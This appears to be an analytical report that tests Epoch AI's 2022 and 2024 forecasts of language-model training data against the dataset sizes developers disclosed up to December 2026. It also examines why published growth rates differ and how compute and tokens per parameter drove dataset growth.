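| Date | Record | 2022 curve | Ratio | 2024 curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.60 | | |
| September 2023 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.86 | | |
| April 2024 | 15 | 5.5 | 2.7 | | |
| June 2024 | 15 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| April 2025 | 40* | 9.3 | 4.3 | 21 | 1.9 |
| April 2026 | 40* | 16 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.80 |
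| September 2026 | 45* | 20 | 2.3 | 72 | 0.63 |
| December 2026 | 45* | 22 | 2.0 | 89 | 0.50 |

The largest disclosed token count began below the 2022 curve because the curve started at the full size of a text collection that Google had used only in part. This record overtook the curve in early 2024 and was more than four times as high by April 2025. Since then the curve has grown by 69% a year, while the record has hardly grown. If nobody publishes a larger count, the curve will catch up with the record, at 45 trillion tokens, in April 2028.

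Growth from 2.5 trillion tokens in October 2022 to DeepSeek's 45 trillion in September 2026 means a doubling every 11.3 months, almost the same as the 11.2 months at the fast end of the forecast's interval. In April 2025, the record dataset had been two and a half times as large as the interval's fastest curve projected.

The 2024 curve started at 10 trillion tokens, when the record was already 15 trillion. By March 2025 the curve had reached 19 trillion and the record 18 trillion, but a month later Llama 4 Scout more than doubled the record to 40 trillion. The curve passed that figure in January 2026 and has stayed above the record since. Even the slowest version of the curve, which grows by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, gives 47 trillion tokens in December 2026, slightly above the record. This does not quite put the record outside the published forecast, because the forecast's full interval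 also covers uncertainty about the starting size.

The record moves in jumps, so the ratio on any one date depends partly on how recently the last jump occurred. The geometric mean of the ratio over the whole period is steadier. For the 2024 curve, it is 1.02 from June 2024 to December 2026. That forecast was about right on average and gave a good rough figure for the middle of the period, but it overestimated the growth rate, so it was too low at first and too high later. For the 2022 curve, the mean is 1.6 from October 2022 to December 2026.

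### The newest large model at each date

Scout's count includes an unknown amount of image and video data, and it stood as the record for 17 months while other developers released newer models. A second test therefore takes the newest large model with a published count at each date:

| Model | Date | Tokens, trillions | Ratio to 2022 curve | Ratio to 2024 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 2.7 | |
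| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | 2.1 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 45* | 2.3 | 0.63 |

The pattern is the same, and the first three rows involve no images. The newest model in April 2026 had a slightly lower token count than the newest model in April 2025, while the 2024 curve more than doubled over that year.

Two other counts from 2026 are close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), published in May, reports 29.2 trillion tokens for a mixture-of-experts model with 230 billion parameters, of which it uses 9.8 billion per token. In June, Microsoft AI (2026) reported 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1. These counts are 1.8 and 1.7 times the 2022 projection, and 0.55 and 0.52 times the 2024 projection. Four developers reported between 28 and 33 trillion tokens in the first half of 2026, so the shortfall against the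 2024 projection was not limited to one company.

The median count for the 2025 models listed earlier was 15.5 trillion tokens, more than the 10.6 trillion that the 2022 forecast projected for the largest dataset in mid-2025.

### A possible count of 100 trillion

A disclosure by MiniMax, a Shanghai company, could change these results. In the launch post for its M3 model, released in June 2026, MiniMax describes rebuilding its supply of data that alternates text and images, and says it is now "able to scale the training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens."

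The sentence describes how much data the company can prepare, not how much M3 processed, and "the order of" covers a wide range. MiniMax's page for the model mentions the rebuilt pipeline but gives no number. Later accounts were firmer. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that training "scales to the order of 100 trillion tokens". Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, wrote that MiniMax had trained M3 on a pipeline "exceeding 100 trillion tokens", about three times the data of its closest Chinese competitors. It also noted that MiniMax had not published the data's composition or its filtering methods.

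*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind M3's attention mechanism, doesn't settle the matter because its main experiment uses a separate model with 109 billion parameters and a budget of 3 trillion tokens.

Training M3 on 100 trillion tokens would have been feasible. Kili Technology gives the model's active parameters as 23 billion, which implies about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over a third of what Meta needed for Llama 3.1-405B. The token count would have been 3.4 times MiniMax's count for M2. The number is plausible, but M3 stays out of the main test because there is no statement of what the company did.

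If MiniMax did train M3 on 100 trillion tokens, the dataset was 5.8 times the size the 2022 curve projected for June 2026 and 1.7 times the size the 2024 curve projected. It would be 4.5 and 1.1 times the respective projections for December. M3's count must be above 89 trillion to exceed the 2024 curve's December projection, so a count of 60 or 70 trillion would set a new record but fall short of that projection.

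### Other starting points and other ways of counting

The next table repeats the December 2026 comparison with one change at a time. A blank means that the change doesn't affect that curve.

| Change | Record, trillions | Ratio to 2022 curve | Ratio to 2024 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45* | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 2022 curve starts in September 2021 | 45* | 1.1 | |
| 2022 curve starts at 1 trillion words | 45* | 4.0 | |
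| 0.75 words per token instead of 0.8 | 45* | 1.9 | |
| 2024 curve starts at 15 trillion tokens | 45* | | 0.34 |
| Tokens from DeepSeek's text-only data | 39.4 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| Models trained on text alone | 36 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Distinct tokens, at Beam's rate of repetition | 25 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| MiniMax M3 counted at 100 trillion | 100* | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The choice of start date affects the 2022 curve most. Even with the September 2021 start, the largest disclosed token count was 2.4 times as high as the curve in April 2025. By December 2026 the largest count is 13% above the curve, and the curve will pass that count, 45 trillion tokens, in March 2027 unless someone publishes a larger one.

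A lower starting size has the opposite effect. *Will We Have Enough Data?*, an article on the first forecast, puts the largest text datasets in 2022 at 10¹² words, half the forecast's starting value. It gives the past growth rate as 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, equivalent to doubling every 15.8 months. Growth at that rate from 10¹² words in October 2022 yields only 11 trillion tokens for December 2026.

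Excluding images and video makes less difference. V4.1-Flash has 39.4 trillion tokens if only DeepSeek's text-only data is counted. If models trained partly on images are excluded, the record is Qwen3's 36 trillion. Neither choice changes the verdict on either projection. The conversion from words to tokens changes the 2022 ratio by 7%, which is small enough to ignore.

Repetition matters more, because the 2022 forecast covers only unique words. At the repetition rate Beam's developers reported, V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion tokens would include about 25 trillion distinct ones, 11% above the 2022 curve. If the model instead made an average of two passes over its data, the distinct count would fall on the curve. DeepSeek has not published the average, so outsiders cannot tell whether the distinct count is above or below the curve.

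The same correction exaggerates the shortfall against the 2024 curve. The curve's starting value of 10 trillion tokens came from models such as DBRX and Llama 3, whose counts are also tokens processed in training. The 0.28 in the table assumes that these early counts contained no repeats. If developers repeated text as often in 2024 as in 2026, the correction lowers both the starting value and the later counts, and the ratio stays at 0.50.

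Even by the strictest count, developers outran the 2022 historical curve for a time, but whether they are still ahead of it depends on facts that are partly unpublished. With the September 2021 start and only text tokens counted, the record in December 2026 equals the 2022 curve. Counting only distinct tokens as well lowers the record's ratio to the curve to 0.55, whereas the same combination would have given 1.2 for Qwen3 in April 2025. No counting choice makes the disclosed datasets match the 2024 curve's growth rate. Apart from M3, every change to the count lowers their ratio to that curve further.

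### The compute-based curves

Both forecasts had a second curve, derived from expected training compute. The 2022 version gives about 16 trillion tokens for the beginning of 2025. The record then was Qwen2.5's 18 trillion, or 1.1 times that. No other curve came as close to the record when forecasting more than two years ahead.

Extended with Epoch AI's published compute forecast, the compute-based projection gives 19 trillion tokens for April 2025, 36 trillion a year later and 55 trillion for December 2026. The disclosed record was 2.1, 1.1 and 0.82 times those figures. The claim that datasets outran the 2022 projection therefore applies to its historical half, but by late 2026 the record had dropped below the compute-based half, at least in the version outsiders can rebuild.

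The same path is one of two reconstructions of the 2024 compute-based curve. The other assumes that compute quadruples every year and gives 97 trillion tokens for December 2026, which puts the record at 46% of the projection. The median of the combined 2024 forecast lies between the historical curve and whichever compute-based path is right. On these figures, the record is between 46% and 82% of that median, so it is clearly below the forecast, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

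The variant with fivefold overtraining gives 43 trillion tokens for April 2025, close to Scout's 40 trillion. It gives about 124 trillion for December 2026, almost three times the record.

### The 2022 estimate of high-quality text

In the 2022 forecast, the world's stock of high-quality text reached about 12 trillion tokens by spring 2024. DBRX's training dataset matched that figure in March 2024, and Llama 3's exceeded it in April, with 15 trillion.

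The paper's median dates for a training run reaching 12 trillion tokens, the estimated stock, were February 2024 on the compute-based curve and mid-2024 on the historical one. That prediction was very accurate, but 12 trillion tokens was not a limit. The record dataset size has since grown to 3.3 times the estimated stock.

The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been roughly right about the stock of text it described, and developers went beyond that stock by using material outside the definition. The 2022 paper defined high-quality text by what developers were choosing at the time, and it listed better filtering and synthetic text among the things that could overturn the forecast.

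Synthetic text accounts for part of the excess. Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, above the 2022 estimate, but had over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for the dataset. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. If Arcee AI used all of them, people wrote at most 9 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens, well below the estimate. The synthetic web text is notable because Villalobos and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and programming.

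MAI-Thinking-1 allows a better comparison using human-written text, because Microsoft AI used no text generated by language models and tried to remove AI-written material from what it collected. Its 30 trillion tokens came from web pages, public code, books, academic papers, news and other sources. That total is 2.3 times the 2022 estimate for June 2026 and above the upper end of the estimate's interval, about 25 trillion.

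This would be decisive if every token were distinct, but the available description does not give the number of passes over the data. With an average of 1.2 passes, the distinct text would be no more than the upper end of the interval, and 2.3 passes would bring it down to the median. At Beam's rate of repetition, MAI-Thinking-1 would have seen about 17 trillion distinct tokens, which is above the median and inside the interval. Beam's distinct count, 13.2 trillion, is almost exactly the 2022 estimate for that month. The headline counts are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be that any one model has learned from far more human text than the estimate allows.

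Open datasets add some evidence, because their sizes don't depend on how often a developer repeats them. Villalobos and colleagues cite RedPajama-Data-v2, a 2023 collection of 30 trillion tokens, which is above the upper end of the interval for that year. In June 2025, *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025) reported that the startup Essential AI had released Essential-Web, a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens, nearly twice the estimate for that month. Some of this text may not be worth training on, but a developer able to select the better half would have about as much as the 2022 paper estimated existed in total, before adding any books, papers or private collections.

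Filtered web text therefore explains more than synthetic text does. The paper's separate estimate for low-quality text, about 930 trillion tokens, already covered the ordinary web, and better filters moved some of that text into the useful category. The count of books, papers and code may therefore have been reasonable, apart from the low figure for books. But the estimate was meant to show when developers would run short, and its most important assumption for that purpose was the boundary between good and bad text. The forecast failed because that boundary moved within two years.

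In the summary of the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues attribute the change in their estimate of the text supply to a different method and to new findings on filtered web pages and repeated training. Fortune likewise reported in 2024 that much had changed since the first forecast, and mentioned techniques that let researchers get more out of the data they already had. Neither compares the projected dataset sizes with the sizes developers later reported. When Villalobos and colleagues replaced their growth rate, the record dataset size was two and a half times what their old curve projected. Epoch AI had warned in 2022 that its assumption of continuing trends was unrealistic, so the later counts contradict the projection more than they contradict what its researchers believed.

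### The 2024 estimate of the stock

DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens are equal to 15% of the 2024 forecast's effective stock of about 300 trillion. The text-only part of DeepSeek's dataset is equal to about 13% of the stock, the same share as Scout's 40 trillion tokens. If the largest run had followed the historical curve, it would have used about 30% of the stock by December 2026.

A limit this far away is hard to test with training runs. The 90% interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, so the record could represent anywhere from under 5% to 45% of the stock. If MiniMax did train M3 on 100 trillion tokens, its dataset reached the bottom of the interval, but an unknown share of those tokens came from images and video. The disclosed counts are consistent with the estimate but are only weak evidence for it.

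DCLM-Pool, a collection of raw text extracted from Common Crawl, allows a more direct check of part of the calculation. It has 240 trillion tokens, whereas the 2024 paper estimated that Common Crawl held 130 trillion, so it is near the top of the paper's interval of 100 trillion to 260 trillion. After the paper's adjustments for quality and repetition, DCLM-Pool has about 150 trillion effective tokens, compared with 80 trillion from the original estimate. A developer that used 45 trillion tokens from Common Crawl alone would then have used 30% of the effective supply instead of 56%.

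Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the supply from how much internet users write. They put the text uploaded in 2024 at 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens, and the accumulated total at 3,100 trillion. The accumulated total includes material on closed platforms, so they treat it as an upper bound for the searchable web. It is six times their central estimate for the searchable web, so the usable stock could be much larger than 300 trillion tokens.

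The paper's 80% interval for exhaustion of the stock runs from 2026 to 2032. The first of those years has almost passed, and the largest disclosed dataset is less than a sixth of the central estimate of the stock. In the most aggressive variant, developers used a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio and the stock ran out in 2025. The largest disclosed run of that year used 40 trillion tokens.

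## Why published growth rates disagree

Epoch AI has published three growth rates for language datasets. The 2022 forecast used about 1.7 times a year and the 2024 forecast used 2.4 times. On its current trend page, Epoch AI gives 3.7 times. The differences compound quickly. The next table applies each rate to the 10 trillion tokens at which the 2024 forecast started, in June of that year:

| Growth a year | Doubling time | After two years, trillions | Date of reaching 300 trillion |
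|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 15.7 months | 29 | late 2030 |
| 2.4 times | 9.5 months | 58 | spring 2028 |
| 3.7 times | 6.4 months | 137 | January 2027 |

The last column holds the effective stock of text constant at the 2024 estimate. Changing the growth rate moves the exhaustion date by almost four years, far more than settling most disputes about how to count tokens would.

The largest disclosed count in June 2026 was 40 trillion tokens, between the first two predictions. The slowest rate, which is also the oldest, is more accurate if the comparison starts from the largest dataset known in June 2024, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. The three rates then give 43, 86 and 205 trillion, and the slowest comes closest to the disclosed count.

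### Reproducing the 3.7 figure

The models on Epoch AI's trend page number 199, from September 2010 to August 2025. A least-squares line through the logarithms of all 199 dataset sizes rises by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.7. The published rate therefore appears to give every model on the list equal weight, however small or uncertain its dataset. Fitting the same kind of line to parts of the list shows how much each choice matters:

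| Models included | Number | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 199 | 3.7 |
| Published by the end of May 2024 | 172 | 3.2 |
| Published by the end of 2017 | 45 | 0.8 |
| Published from 2018 | 154 | 5.7 |
| Published from 2020 | 120 | 6.1 |
| All except those trained on three small test collections | 160 | 3.2 |
| Published by the end of May 2024, without the small test collections | 133 | 2.9 |
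| All except five with undisclosed counts | 194 | 3.6 |

These fits keep the table's mixture of words and tokens, which has little effect on a slope this steep.

### The first and last year

Starting in 2010 instead of 1990 probably explains much of the increase from 1.7 to 2.4, but it can't explain the further increase to 3.7, because the list used to calculate that rate also starts in 2010.

Almost all the growth on that list came after 2017. Until then, the fitted line slopes slightly downwards, because researchers were still publishing notable models trained on a few million words or fewer. A line that starts in 2018 or 2020 is much steeper than one that starts in 2010, even though developers supposedly began to worry about running out of text during the years it covers.

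A straight line fits such a curve badly at both ends. In August 2025 the fitted line is at only about 6 trillion tokens, and 13 of the 14 listed models from that year are above the line. The growth rate of 3.7 is therefore the slope of a line that runs well below the largest datasets. Applying it to a starting value of 15 or 40 trillion tokens combines the growth of one group of models with the size of another.

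The growth rate also depends on the last year included. If the list ends in May 2024, just before the 2024 forecast appeared, the rate is 3.2 times a year. Adding the 27 later models raises it to 3.7. Models from 2026 with around 30 trillion tokens would probably raise it further, because the trend line, extended to April 2026, gives only 16 trillion. The published rate could therefore keep rising even if the largest datasets hardly grow.

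### Which models count

The 2024 rate came from a narrower sample. Villalobos and colleagues selected about 80 large language models from a database of over 300 models. The current list has more than twice as many, and many of them are small. They include recurrent networks (an older design that reads text one word at a time) and models for answering questions about short passages.

Many small models could qualify for Epoch AI's notable group because a model can enter by setting a record on a recognised benchmark, even if its dataset is small. In the 2010s, researchers often compared designs by training them on the same fixed collection, such as the Penn Treebank, with about 0.9 million words, or the two WikiText collections, with 2 million and 100 million. The list has 39 entries at these sizes, a fifth of the total, and the last dates from June 2022. Excluding them lowers the growth rate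 from 3.7 to 3.2 times a year.

This result needs some care, because removing models for having small datasets would flatten almost any rising trend. But the researchers who trained these models had kept the datasets small so that their results would be comparable. The later disappearance of such models reflects a change in research habits more than how fast developers were gathering text.

Without the test collections and everything after May 2024, the rate is 2.9 times a year, or 0.47 orders of magnitude, just inside the 2024 forecast's interval of 0.27 to 0.48. The rest of the difference from 2.4 presumably comes from the other models that the 2024 sample left out, and from entries that Epoch AI has since added or revised.

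The rules for notability have changed too. The citation threshold in the 2022 study was 1,000. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a documentation page for the database, it is now 5,000, and a model can also qualify if its training run cost more than both $1 million in 2023 dollars and 1% of the cost of the most expensive run to date.

New models have had little time to collect 5,000 citations, so many must qualify by cost, number of users or benchmark results. The cost rule in particular favours models trained on a lot of text. Older models rarely cost $1 million, but they have had more time to be cited, and an innovative small model could be cited as easily as a large one. The rules therefore tend to favour large datasets more strongly in recent years, which makes the trend line steeper. It is hard to say how much steeper without the list of models that each rule admitted.

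The database also covers some periods better than others. By June 2026 the full database contained 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards but only 131 from 2010 to 2018. Epoch AI calls its coverage of the earlier group less thorough, and its coverage before 2010 "quite sparse". The 1.7 rate was low because it included models from the 1990s and 2000s, the period with the weakest data.

### Typical models and the largest ones

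The choice between fitting a line to all models and fitting it to the largest has the greatest effect. Here are the listed datasets for 2017 and 2024:

| | 2017 | 2024 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 90 thousand | 1.5 trillion | 11 times |
| Median | 2 million | 7.6 trillion | 8.7 times |
| Largest | 130 billion | 18 trillion | 2.0 times |

The smallest training datasets on the list grew much faster than the largest. In 2017 the list included models trained on less text than a single novel and Google models trained on billions of words. By 2024 every listed model was trained on at least a trillion words. Over those seven years, the median dataset grew nearly four-million-fold and the largest about 140-fold.

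Comparing datasets over a longer period gives nearly the same growth rate for the largest ones. The early version of Word2Vec, a Google method for representing words as lists of numbers, used 33 billion words in October 2013. Qwen3 used about 1,100 times as many in April 2025, at 36 trillion tokens, which works out to growth of 1.8 times a year. Very large datasets existed early because some models needed little compute to train on them. Word2Vec took about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and GPT-3 took roughly eight million times as much. Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, has a listed dataset size of 390 billion, slightly larger than GPT-3's 370 billion.

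All three published rates come from samples of notable or large models, not from growth in the size of the largest dataset. Both forecasts nevertheless applied their rates to the largest known dataset. Training compute seems to have grown at nearly the same rate for typical and leading models. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to notable models and to the models with the most compute, and recommended a rate of 4 to 5 times a year for both. For datasets, the same two approaches give rates of 3.7 and about 2 times a year, respectively.

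Growth in training compute is a rough check on which rate is more plausible for the largest runs. Training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. If developers split the increase equally between model size and data, as the Chinchilla law recommends, the data should grow by the square root of 4.4, or about 2.1 times a year. That is close to the growth of the largest datasets. However, the compute figure covers every kind of model, and developers didn't follow the Chinchilla law for most of the period.

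### Counts that developers never published

The 2024 forecast left out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra because their developers had not reported dataset sizes. It did not exclude every outside estimate, because the large datasets it mentions include PaLM 2's, whose size outsiders had estimated. The current list gives 4.9 trillion for GPT-4 and 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss-120b figure is imputed, apparently by outsiders who calculated it from compute.

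These entries can be very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" record, for which the 90% interval extends by a factor of 31 in either direction. The label describes the least certain number in a record, which for GPT-4 may be compute rather than dataset size. Still, the dataset figure has varied. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), which used Epoch AI's data, put GPT-4 at almost 13 trillion tokens, or about 9.75 trillion words, twice the value now listed.

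Removing the five models with imputed token counts (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Grok-1 and the two gpt-oss models) lowers the slope of the trend line fitted to all the models only from 3.7 to 3.6 times a year. Imputed counts matter far more in a comparison of the largest datasets, because a single entry can be an endpoint. Growth from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion is 2.7 times a year. Using gpt-oss-120b's imputed 150 trillion as the endpoint instead raises the rate to 3.3 times a year.

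### How the figure spread

Other organisations repeated Epoch AI's rates as its database changed, so several versions have been published. In January 2025, Our World in Data wrote that datasets for large language models had tripled every year since 2010. *The 2025 AI Index Report*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gives a doubling time of eight months, or growth of 2.8 times a year. The investment firm BOND used Epoch AI's data from May 2025 and put annual growth at 260% on one slide and 250% on another.

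BOND's percentages are easy to misread. An increase of 260% makes a dataset 3.6 times as large, not 2.6 times, and 250% makes it 3.5 times as large. BOND describes the growth as lasting fifteen years, which at 3.6 times a year would multiply a dataset by more than 200 million. The actual increase is less than 6 million-fold from the first model on Epoch AI's list, trained on 6.4 million words in 2010, to Qwen3 in 2025. The rate fairly describes the trend across all the models, but a reader could easily mistake it for the growth of the leading ones.

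Our World in Data gives a doubling time of nine to ten months for training data in general since 2010, which coincidentally matches the 2024 forecast's nine and a half months for large language models. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the Our World in Data figure also covers images, games and other kinds of data.

A year later, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* was more cautious about the recent trend. It put leading models' training datasets at tens of trillions of tokens but warned that the latest data were incomplete because major developers disclose so little.

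### The disclosed record by period

The counts developers published for themselves avoid the problem of which small models to include, but their growth rate depends heavily on the endpoints:

| From | To | Increase | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | 133 times | 2.7 times |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 110 times | 2.2 times |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 150 times | 2.2 times |
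| mT5-XXL, October 2020 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 45 times | 1.9 times |

Ending the period one year later lowers the growth rate from 2.7 to 2.2. Also starting it five months later, with Google's multilingual mT5-XXL, lowers the rate further to 1.9. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not set a record, with V4.1-Flash, which did, gives the same result.

None of these averages describes what happened in a typical year. Split into periods, the disclosed record looks like this, with an asterisk for totals that include images or video:

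| Period | Record, trillions of tokens | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to October 2022 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.2 times |
| October 2022 to April 2025 | 1.5 to 40* | 3.7 times |
| April 2025 to September 2026 | 40* to 45* | 1.1 times |

The first period leaves out the jump from GPT-3's 0.3 trillion tokens to mT5-XXL's 1 trillion in 2020. Counted from GPT-3, the record grew 1.9 times a year until October 2022, but most of that growth came in the first five months. Token counts for the very large models stayed flat for even longer, since Gopher in December 2021 only matched GPT-3's count.

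The surge that followed happens to match Epoch AI's rate of 3.7 times a year, though that rate comes from a different set of models and a much longer period. Most of the rise came between Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, when the record grew twentyfold, or 5.7 times a year.

A single exponential curve drawn from GPT-3 to V4.1-Flash gives only about 14 trillion tokens for April 2025, when the record was almost three times that. Extending the growth rate from GPT-3 to Scout, 2.7 times a year, gives about 170 trillion tokens for September 2026, nearly four times what DeepSeek reported. Growth has slowed by a similar amount for text alone, with the record rising between 7% and 18% a year since Qwen3.

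## Compute and tokens per parameter as sources of the forecast error

The number of tokens in a training run depends on how much compute the developer uses and how it divides that compute between tokens and parameters. For its compute-based curves, Epoch AI forecast the compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. For the models with the largest disclosed counts in 2025 and 2026, both inputs were far off, but in opposite directions, so the errors largely cancelled.

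### The formula

Let r be the number of tokens per active parameter, so that N = D/r. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/r, and therefore

D = √(rC/6).

The compute-based curve is the same formula with r = 20. Dividing one by the other cancels the compute, so a model's token count differs from the curve's value for the same compute by a factor of

√(r/20).

A model with 80 tokens per parameter has twice as many tokens as the curve gives for its compute, and a model with 5 has half as many. *InfoLaw* (2026), a study of scaling with repeated data, uses the same relation, in which a model overtrained by a factor of m has √m times the optimal number of tokens and 1/√m times the optimal size.

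Applied to six models, the formula gives:

| Model | Active parameters, billions | Tokens seen, trillions | Compute, FLOP | Tokens per parameter | Tokens at 20 per parameter, trillions | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 0.3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1.4 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 39 | 11 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 673 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
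| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,636 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 | 45 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,813 | 3.8 | 12 |

The last row uses the upper end of V4.1-Flash's range of 8 to 16 billion active parameters. At 8 billion, the ratio doubles and the factor rises to 17.

The compute column comes from 6ND, which leaves out some of the arithmetic, such as comparing tokens in a long passage with each other. Epoch AI's compute figure matches 6ND for Llama 3.1 405B, but is about 3% higher for DeepSeek-V3 and 25% higher for Llama 3-70B. A 25% error would change the factor by about 11%, because the factor depends on the square root of compute. If V4-Pro's compute were 25% higher, its factor would be 5.2 instead of 5.8.

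The benchmark of 20 tokens per parameter is also uncertain. Meta's scaling experiments implied a best ratio of about 40 for a dense model at the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so that model's factor of 1.4 roughly matches Meta's scaling law. Under the rule in *InfoLaw*, the best ratio instead falls as compute grows, because the best model size grows slightly faster than the best token count. Neither correction is nearly large enough to explain a ratio in the hundreds.

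### What made the datasets grow

Training tokens rose 52-fold between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Compute rose 120-fold, which accounts for a factor of √120, or 11. Tokens per parameter rose 22-fold, which accounts for the remaining factor of √22, or 4.7.

Most of that factor of 4.7 came from a one-time correction. At a given level of compute, moving from GPT-3's ratio to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter multiplies the token count by 3.4, while moving from 20 to 39 multiplies it by only another 1.4. A trend line fitted to those years includes the correction and projects it forward as if it could recur.

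The token count rose 2.1-fold from Llama 3.1 405B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though DeepSeek used about a quarter of Meta's compute. The drop in compute alone would have halved the number of tokens, but DeepSeek used 17 times as many tokens per parameter, which alone would have multiplied the count by 4.2. The next table splits this change and three others in the same way. In each row, the last two columns multiply to the change in tokens, apart from rounding.

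| From | To | Change in tokens | Due to compute | Due to tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 52 | 11 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.51 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.64 |

The last row covers the year dataset growth stopped. V4-Pro took twice as much compute to train as Qwen3-235B had a year earlier, but DeepSeek used the extra compute to train a larger model.

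The 2024 historical curve has datasets growing 2.4 times a year and does not include compute. If the number of tokens per parameter, r, stays constant, compute must grow by the square of that rate, or 5.8 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6. The curve could therefore hold only if compute grew at a rate near the top of that range or r kept rising.

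The ratio of training tokens to parameters rose quickly for a while. Among models with a value in Epoch AI's table, the median went from 42 tokens per active parameter for those published in 2023 to 214 for those published in 2024. Each year has only 13 such models, and some of the models are small.

### Why developers raised the ratio

A model with fewer active parameters costs less to run. If DeepSeek had spent V4-Pro's training compute at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have trained a model with 284 billion active parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. That model would have needed 5.8 times as much arithmetic as V4-Pro to produce each token. Villalobos and colleagues described training a smaller model on more data as attractive in 2024 because compute was scarce relative to data.

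Overtraining is clearest in small models. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, as van Duijn and colleagues note. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to overtrain. Some developers have a model produce many answers to the same question, and a model that is cheaper to run can produce more of them for the same money. The paper finds that overtraining is worthwhile when the budget covers this repeated sampling as well as training. However, it mistakenly puts Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio. The model was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended 20.

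The switch to mixtures of experts also raised the ratio of tokens to parameters. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law at Amazon to mixture-of-experts models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed compute budget, the predicted loss kept falling as the share of parameters left inactive for each token rose. It was lowest when 98.5% were inactive, the highest share they had data for.

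Sarkar and colleagues found a limit on the share of idle parameters only when they accounted for real hardware. On four computing nodes running for five days, models with more than 96% of their parameters idle ran too inefficiently to deliver the planned compute. That threshold is specific to one small cluster, and V4-Pro exceeds it, with 97% of its parameters idle for any one token.

Sparser models also do best with more training text. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that, at every compute budget it considers, adding experts lowers the optimal number of active parameters and raises the optimal number of tokens. It also cites a model with 0.85 billion active parameters and 17.5 billion in total that matched a dense model of 6.1 billion for less than a seventh of the compute. A developer who moves to this design would therefore raise r even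 if the cost of running the model were not a concern.

It is unclear how much of V4-Pro's ratio comes from its sparse architecture and how much from overtraining. If the best ratio for so sparse a model were 240 tokens per active parameter instead of 20, the architecture would account for a factor of 3.5 and overtraining for only 1.7. There is little evidence for any particular best ratio at this scale, since V4-Pro has 18 times as many active parameters as the largest model used to derive the Amazon scaling law.

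### Active or total parameters

The ratio looks very different when the denominator is the total number of parameters:

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 484 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 673 | 21 |
| GLM-5 | 713 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,636 | 153 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2,813 | 82 |

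By total parameters, V4-Pro is almost exactly at the Chinchilla ratio and Kimi K2 is below it. This may not be a coincidence, because *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter and fell on either side. The number of experts used per token also affected the results, so neither total nor active parameters are a sufficient denominator alone.

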